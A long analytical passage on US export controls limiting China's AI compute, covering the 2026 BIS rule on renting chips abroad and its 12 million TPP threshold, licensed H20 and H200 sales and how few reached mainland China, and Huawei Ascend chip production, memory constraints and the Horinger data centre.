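IFP made the forecast before the rule came out. If the rule ended all renting abroad and nothing replaced it, China would have about a third less compute at the end of 2027 than IFP expected, but still more than it has now. The actual reduction depends on enforcement, and Rhodium Group thinks the policy could move toward either robust enforcement or a deal with China.

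Other estimates vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated in May that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's own, compared with 28 per cent on IFP's figures. King assumed what share of the cloud Chinese customers use, so the figure shows what is possible rather than what has been observed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an earlier estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China's total, including Western cloud services. A second ChinaTalk analyst checked this by estimating how much compute China's AI companies needed, and got 2.8 million. That analyst admitted to a lot of guesswork, so the match is only partly reassuring.

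Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute. IFP puts the number of rented chips at a million, and estimates from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis imply roughly 1.1 million smuggled ones. Together these make up 46 per cent of IFP's total, which is consistent with Grunewald's estimate.

A few large customers probably account for much of the renting. The American company Oracle runs a cluster in Southeast Asia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. SemiAnalysis expected this one cluster to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the summer of 2026. That is roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, or more than half of IFP's figure for all Chinese renting. Megaspeed, which rented to Alibaba, bought a total of 136,000 chips. A rule that covered only very large rentals could therefore affect most of the market even if it exempted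 most customers.

### What the rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS published it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

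The rule attaches a condition to the chip, which BIS has always had the power to control, instead of declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that gives companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau a "significant" amount of compute. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

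Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million of total processing performance (TPP), summed over all the chips the customers can access. The chips may be in one data centre or in several linked ones, which share resources and balance their workloads over a network as a unified whole. Without the provision on linked sites, an operator could split a large cluster between two buildings to stay under the limit. Splitting has become normal at the frontier anyway, because limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*).

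The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips for local banks and now wants to rent them to Alibaba, the change of use requires a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the original purchase. Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that those who continue without one "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that depends on buying each new generation of Nvidia chips.

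BIS will review applications case by case, without the presumption of denial it applied to most chip exports to China after October 2023. The rule therefore lets the government approve or refuse each large rental, but does not ban them.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a worse position in the export control system.

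The main exceptions are narrower than they first appear:

- **Recommender systems:** the data-centre control does not apply to commercial systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.
- **American companies:** their exemption from the five-country licence does not extend to the data-centre control, so Oracle would still need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese AI developer.
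- **Shipments on the way:** a 30-day clause protects some chips that were already in transit.

The first exception is particularly useful to ByteDance, whose main products run on recommender systems. Those systems and language models can use the same Nvidia chips, so an operator that rents ByteDance a hundred thousand chips for recommending videos would need a way to tell whether ByteDance was also training an agent on them.

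### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s perform about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The threshold applies to the cluster's size and does not limit how long a customer may use the cluster.

| Training job | Compute | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
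| R1's training from V3's base model | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 96 days |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 127 days |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about a year |
| A run of GPT-6 Astra's size | 10²⁷ FLOP | more than a century |

The threshold thus rules out frontier-scale training on a single unlicensed rental. The largest cluster it permits is less than 1 per cent of the size of the one that Jensen Huang said trained GPT-6 Astra. BIS overstates the rule's effect, however, when it says that the rule prevents the use of chips at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. V4-Flash reasons about as well as a leading American model of late 2025, and a Chinese company could, without a licence, pretrain another model the size of V4-Flash in a little over three months.

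The later stages of agent training fit under the threshold even more easily. R1's reasoning training would take about a week, though reinforcement learning on tasks of several hundred steps uses much more compute. TPP also doesn't measure memory, which often limits agents. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so 758 H200s are just as legal as 758 H100s and have about 107 terabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, that can hold 33 copies of V4-Pro, with no room set aside for the records of their tasks.

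A fixed threshold also allows more capable models as training methods improve, as they did between Llama 3.1 and V3. If the compute needed for a given ability halves in a year, a cluster of 758 H100s can then train a model with that ability in half the time. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to restrict the same abilities, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

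A developer could also rent many small clusters, such as 758 H100s from each of ten separate operators, for a total of 7,580. Pretraining across all of them would be difficult because the chips have to exchange results continually, and networking the sites closely enough would probably make them linked data centres. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because each site can run its own copies of the agent and send back only the finished attempts. Whether that would count as linking the sites depends on how BIS reads "a unified whole".

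It is also debatable whether the rule's limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. The text refers to compute supplied to "an entity" from the listed countries. A site with a hundred Chinese customers could rent them a total of 75,800 H100s without a licence if the limit applies to each customer, but only 758 if it applies to all of them together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and lists how the rule adds up compute among the main issues for public comment.

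But small rentals could hardly replace the large ones. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 rentals at exactly the threshold to match the million H100-equivalents that IFP says they rent now, and a single developer with good legal advice might assemble ten.

### Chips in America and companies that look foreign

The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, because it is a condition on exports and a chip sent from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. These would be easier to monitor than a site in Malaysia, and an American court could order one to shut down. Until that happened, though, a Chinese developer could train a model there large enough to require a licence in Johor.

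Ownership is harder to deal with because the rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which may reveal little about the customer's ties to China. Megaspeed, for example, was a Singaporean company on paper. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. A customer set up in the same way could rent chips as a Singaporean company and train models for a Chinese one.

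BIS anticipated some of this by covering compute supplied "directly or indirectly", which should include compute that a middleman passes on. The rule also requires data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, so a diligent operator would have reason to ask about Alibaba's loan. But a loan doesn't change where a company is headquartered, and operators earn money by accepting customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, has recommended stronger checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent this kind of capacity, according to ServerNews.

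The government has few independent ways to check. The location checks that Congress is considering against smuggling would confirm that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, but not who is using it. ChinaTalk argues that the United States cannot know how much compute Chinese companies rent, or what they do with it, unless cloud companies have to identify their customers and the government can see the results. Banks have followed similar "know your customer" rules for decades, and although they still launder some money, investigators have records to follow.

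Renting chips to train a model also differs from renting them to serve one. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) credits the rule with closing the remote-access loophole but notes that American-owned data centres still rent chips to companies that run Chinese models for customers around the world. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. This brings Chinese developers users and some revenue but no chips to train on, so it matters more for commercial competition than for the safety argument. But it also means that limits on China's own compute will not limit how many copies of a Chinese open-weight agent run worldwide.

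### The first two weeks

The rule had commercial effects well before its February deadline. Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments, and Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that Dell and Super Micro had reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks had put loans for related projects on hold, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

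Most of this is second-hand, and two weeks is too short to tell a pause from a lasting change. Some operators may be waiting to see how hard a licence is to get. The sales could also increase smuggling. A chip in a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant is at least in a known place. If its owner sells it in a hurry, the highest bidder may be a smuggler, and a Chinese company that has lost its rented chips will have more reason to buy from one.

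A provider can also cut off a rented chip at once, as Amodei argued in 2025, which is impossible with a chip in Shenzhen. Rentals have a further safety advantage because the owner of the chips can set conditions. BIS could use its case-by-case reviews to license a large rental only if the developer agreed to outside testing of the agents it trained there. BIS has not announced any such condition, and the rule's stated reasons are military and intelligence uses of AI. A Chinese developer might refuse the testing, but once the rentals end, the United States will have no contract in which to ask for it.

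### Congress, industry and the host countries

The rule controls chips, so it depends on BIS treating a change in who rents them as a kind of transfer. The Remote Access Security Act would provide a firmer basis by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. Because it would regulate access rather than shipment, it could also cover chips that had never left the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending measures.

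In the same month as the House vote, the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200s to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the two developments sent "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to achieve. The November rule has not removed the contradiction. A Chinese company may now apply to buy H200s for use in China, and it also needs a licence to rent a thousand of them in Singapore, even though the United States can switch off only the chips in Singapore.

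Industry's objections so far concern cost and legal certainty. In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that limits on remote access could increase compliance requirements for cloud providers and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Operators who signed Chinese tenants while the 2009 and 2014 opinions were in effect have reason to dispute those assertions.

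The host countries have their own reasons to object. The rule makes their companies apply for licences that American companies operating there can avoid, and it threatens their governments with import restrictions if they fail to police it. American partners and allies protested when the AI Diffusion Rule put licence requirements on much of the world in 2025, and BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. The five host countries have less influence than that larger group, and a government that complains loudly may fear appearing to tolerate evasion. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, after which it will have about four weeks to change the threshold before existing rentals need a licence.

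## Nvidia's H20 and H200: chips the United States chose to license

The US government decided whether Nvidia could sell the H20 and H200 to China, whereas it had not approved the smuggled chips and did not have to approve the rented ones. It stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and let them resume that summer. In December 2025 it also allowed sales of the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on BIS's measure of chip power. A year later, only a small share of the chips the United States had permitted were in mainland China, mostly because the Chinese government would not let them in.

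### A weak chip for pretraining, a useful one for agents

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 revision ended sales of the H800. That revision covered many data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 or more, and Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to bring its TPP down to 2,368. The revision no longer restricted the speed of links between chips, and Nvidia left these at full speed. It also gave the H20 more memory than the H100.

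| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 256 GB | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 190 GB | 8,000 GB/s |

The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 990 trillion for the H100 or H800. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 54 days. The same number of H20s, working at the same fraction of their peak speed, would have needed about a year.

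Inference depends more on memory, and the slower of reading the parameters and doing the arithmetic sets the pace:

time per step ≈ the larger of (bytes to read ÷ memory speed) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

A model that uses all of its 35 billion parameters for every token takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21, so on a single attempt the H20 can generate up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 only 48. The H100 is faster when a chip works on many attempts at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them. Above about 37 simultaneous attempts, arithmetic speed limits the H20, while the H100 can handle nearly 300 before reaching that limit.

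But agents' attempts are long, and the chip has to store and read a separate record for each. In this example, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for those records, compared with 10 on the H100. A developer could therefore generate many of its reinforcement learning attempts on H20s and keep its H800s for updating the model.

### The H20's ban and return

TPP does not measure memory, so the existing threshold did not cover the H20. In April 2025 the government wrote to Nvidia requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the same memory or link speed. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

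By then Chinese officials had turned against the chip. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, citing proposals in Congress for location tracking. Nvidia denied building any. It sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, when sales were legal again, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

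### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed them. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit the limits, as it designed the H20 to fit earlier ones.

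To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- **Supply:** The sale must not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume:** The chips sent to China and Macau must have no more than half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale there.
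- **Users:** Military, intelligence and weapons users may not have the chips or reach them over a network. The buyer must screen its remote customers, and BIS must receive a list of those from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared.

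The volume cap is looser than it sounds because it counts every H200 sold in the United States since 2024 and allows one sale to China for every two of them. It also applies to each product separately, so Chinese buyers could get half as many H200s as Americans, plus half as many MI325Xs. But the cap stops growing once American customers have moved on to newer chips.

The rule covers only exports from the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip has to enter the United States before it can go to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Bringing the chips into the country first lets the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff instead, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

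Case-by-case review also applies only to buyers located in China or Macau, so BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

Under one condition, a cloud company that buys H200s may not pass on the parameters of a model trained on them to anyone it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes open-weight models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing any model it trained on H200s, but BIS would struggle to prove which chips had trained a particular model. No condition covers how carefully the buyer builds or tests its agents.

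### A million permitted, about 40,000 delivered

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that about one million H200s would greatly enlarge China's compute. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips would count as about one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the sales would have increased its total by about half. A developer with all the H200s in one cluster could complete a training run of GPT-6 Astra's size in about a month.

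The United States approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, or one million in total, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Far fewer arrived, and Grunewald puts the number in mainland China at about 40,000 by November 2026.

American officials do not seem to have caused the shortfall. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access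 in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the number of licensed buyers was still growing at that point.

The Chinese government had its own licensing system. According to The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000. The government wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. When ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, most of the H200s that the United States allowed each company to buy still had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough power to run them.

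In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need 840 megawatts. One of Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, which fits Grunewald's estimate if there were four such companies.

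| H200s | Number |
|---|---|
| Ten licensed buyers at up to 100,000 each | up to 1 million |
| Chinese government's reported limit, July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Delivered to mainland China, on Grunewald's estimate | about 40,000 |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, that would buy about 70,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost more than $20 billion. Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before that quarter unlikely. Nvidia or a distributor may still have owned most of the stockpile, or the two sources may have been wrong about its size.

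Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government let in. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The worldwide memory shortage may explain some of that increase.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Even if each card scored just under the 4,800 threshold, the order would supply at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents of arithmetic. Graphics cards usually have slower memory and links than data-centre chips, so they are a poor substitute for H200s in a large training run. But the order is many times larger than Nvidia's licensed sales, and the January rule's cap does not apply to it.

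### The licences in December 2026

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned the week before over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, though he was chief executive again when he testified on 3 December. BIS had announced its remote-access rule the day before Kress spoke. Either event, or the hundreds of thousands of chips stuck in Hong Kong, could have made Nvidia more cautious.

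The government has not withdrawn the January rule. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December it was still willing to consider H200 sales case by case. House leaders released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a vote could follow that week. The bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would not ban the H200, but Faisal reports that Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. With that review in place, a later administration could not reopen large sales as quietly as this one did.

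### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang has long argued that the United States should sell to China. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". In his Senate testimony he said the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and in greater numbers. A developer that writes its programs for Nvidia's software has to rewrite and retest much of that work to switch to Huawei's chips. Each sale also denies Huawei some revenue and a customer who would help it find faults. And as long as Chinese companies need American chips, the United States can use the threat of withholding them as leverage.

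The revenue matters to Nvidia but is a weak reason for the United States to allow the sales. A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips brings in about $600 million. While memory remains scarce, each H200 for China uses memory that could have gone into a chip for another customer, so Nvidia gains only the difference in profit between the two. The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China do not take factory capacity from American users, but it has no similar condition for memory.

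The better argument for licensing these chips is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, and the Chinese government has taken that prospect seriously enough to act against it. Officials reserve H200s for training, where American hardware is hardest to replace, and favour Chinese chips for inference, which guarantees Huawei a large market. Under that policy, an H200 mostly adds to China's compute instead of displacing a Huawei Ascend chip. Some dependence would remain, because Nvidia's software is also hardest to replace in training. But the United States could use that dependence only by withholding future chips, since those already delivered would keep working for years.

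Critics object that the H200 directly supports the training the controls are meant to limit. It is at least as good as the H100, which the United States has refused to sell to China since 2022. According to the safety argument, every large sale also shortens the American lead.

Forty thousand chips are too few to settle the dispute. They could hardly have taken much business from Huawei or made a developer more dependent on Nvidia. They also add little to the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad and the similar number that smugglers may have delivered, so nobody can attribute a strong Chinese model in 2026 to the licences. The effect on a single company could be larger, since a developer with 10,000 H200s could pretrain a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in four weeks.

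Chinese companies would have bought many more chips, but their government chose to do without the extra compute. That refusal is better evidence about dependence than the chips that did arrive. The government may have expected Huawei to fill the gap, or it may have been bargaining for better terms. In either case, American permission to sell did not produce the dependence that Huang and Lutnick wanted. It also did not give China a million chips, though the Chinese government could change its mind at any time. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist and a single developer could use them all, a training run of GPT-6 Astra's size would take about seven weeks on them.

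## Huawei's Ascend: whether China can make its own training chips

The Chinese government kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland, giving up compute that Huawei would have to replace. Huawei struggles to make enough Ascend chips, and to make them good enough for training. In September 2026, it dropped plans to sell them abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

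### Performance and output

| Chip | Arithmetic, in H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s |
| Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | about 2.5 | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s |

On this measure, the two versions of the 950 do less arithmetic than their predecessor, the 910C. Many of the 910C's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the 950, and it shrank each of the two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. The 950's total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, half the H100's but more than three times that of the H20, the chip Nvidia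 weakened for China.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. Its median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million Ascends and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in compute is wider. Huawei's chips would provide the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Taking the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that to only 6 per cent. Still, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be nearly as much compute as IFP thinks Chinese companies rent abroad.

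### Printing the circuits

Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print finer features. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Netherlands bars ASML from selling them to China and also restricts sales of its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, as TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* explains. SMIC therefore relies on deep ultraviolet machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print finer features than one exposure allows, it splits a layer of the circuit into several exposures and aligns each with the last. This takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error.

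SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser, and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Huawei can still make faster chips by putting more silicon into each package, as it plans to, but larger packages need more working dies.

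### The share of usable dies

A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects fall at random, then:

usable share ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

SMIC does not publish its defect rate. In an illustration by Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but at the same defect rate only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. At that rate, 18 per cent of the old Ascend's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the new Ascend's dies. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would then yield enough working dies for about 9 chips of the old design or 31 of the new, which explains why Huawei accepted a smaller processor.

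These yields are poor, but they don't explain why Huawei makes so few chips. At 31 chips per wafer, all the 950s Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 2,900 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC has other customers for those wafers, and its real defect rate may be worse, but 2,900 wafers is only about 5% of the 2026 capacity.

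The controls are meant to keep Huawei out of TSMC's factories, which have higher yields, but they have not fully succeeded. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo.

### Memory

Huawei's tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Before the United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Chinese production is only beginning. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Huawei has adapted its products to whatever memory it can find:

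| Ascends in 2026 (Epoch AI's medians) | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 of the 950PR | slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 of the 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 240,000 of the 950DT | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 of the 950DT | smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Even without them, Chinese HBM goes into fewer than one in five of the year's Ascends.

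If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers provide would raise that share to 11 per cent. Memory would no longer be the only constraint by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold.

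On an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But 15 million H100-equivalents could in principle complete a training run of GPT-6 Astra's size in two days. Huawei could therefore stay far behind Nvidia and still supply enough compute within a few years to train any agent that exists today.

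The controls on memory also cover the machines for making it. HBM makers etch tiny vertical channels through each layer of a stack and fill them with metal to connect the layers. Epoch AI notes that export controls cover the etching machines that Lam Research, an American company, makes for this step, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron.

### Links and software

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a rack so that every chip can send data at full speed, 900 gigabytes per second, at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 chips at about 400 gigabytes per second each. Huawei's next system, due in the last quarter of 2026, will join 8,192 chips in eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack.

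At that size, Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Data for a distant chip passes through shared switches, where it may have to queue. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's figures that each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes per second into the network, but less may arrive at the other end. The design suits a mixture-of-experts model fairly well, because the experts can be spread over many chips and exchange mostly small messages. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the whole system works.

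Export controls have the least effect on this step, since Huawei designs its own network and writes its own software, CANN. But developers have used Nvidia's CUDA far more for training at the largest scale, and that use reveals its faults. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

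Analysts disagree about how much has changed since. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that CANN remained years behind CUDA. In October, Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, called Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. They tested the 950PR's computing and memory performance and examined the Ascend software that DeepSeek had released. Their tests are good evidence about the chip, but R2 failed while training on a whole cluster, and only another such run can show whether Huawei has fixed the problem.

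### Horinger: plenty of power, few chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026), it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei does not publish the site's capacity, so researchers estimated it from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on each roof, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that must be removed. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, about 286 megawatts in all. Blurred colours on the fans showed that the blades were turning, and vapour above a cooling tower suggested that it was in use, so three of the four buildings appeared to be running. To judge which chips were inside, the researchers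 used Huawei's estimated sales and allowed four months for installation. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000, which would put Horinger at 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. The images can't show the chips, so the estimate is wrong if Huawei has installed something else. But a broad search found only two other Chinese sites that looked likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the conclusion doesn't depend on having picked an unusually small site.

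Cottier and Bye attribute this to China having abundant energy and too few good chips. The power figures support their explanation. Horinger's working buildings supply 170 megawatts to their servers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas an actual H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts even including cooling. China has enough electricity to tolerate this inefficiency, but its chip supply is a tighter limit. If Huawei had put every 910C it had sold by March 2026 into one site, that site would have had only about three fifths of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, after a building for the 950 series opens.

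At 40 per cent of peak speed, all the chips now running at Horinger would need about a year for a training run of GPT-6 Astra's size. They could pretrain a model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size in less than four days. So China already has enough of its own hardware for training runs like those of DeepSeek, its best-known developer, provided the chips can work together.

### Running a model and training one

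Claims that a model "uses Chinese chips" often omit whether the chips trained it or only run it. One example is GLM-5, a model for agents that the Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in February 2026. It has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. According to some reports, Zhipu trained it entirely on Huawei's chips.

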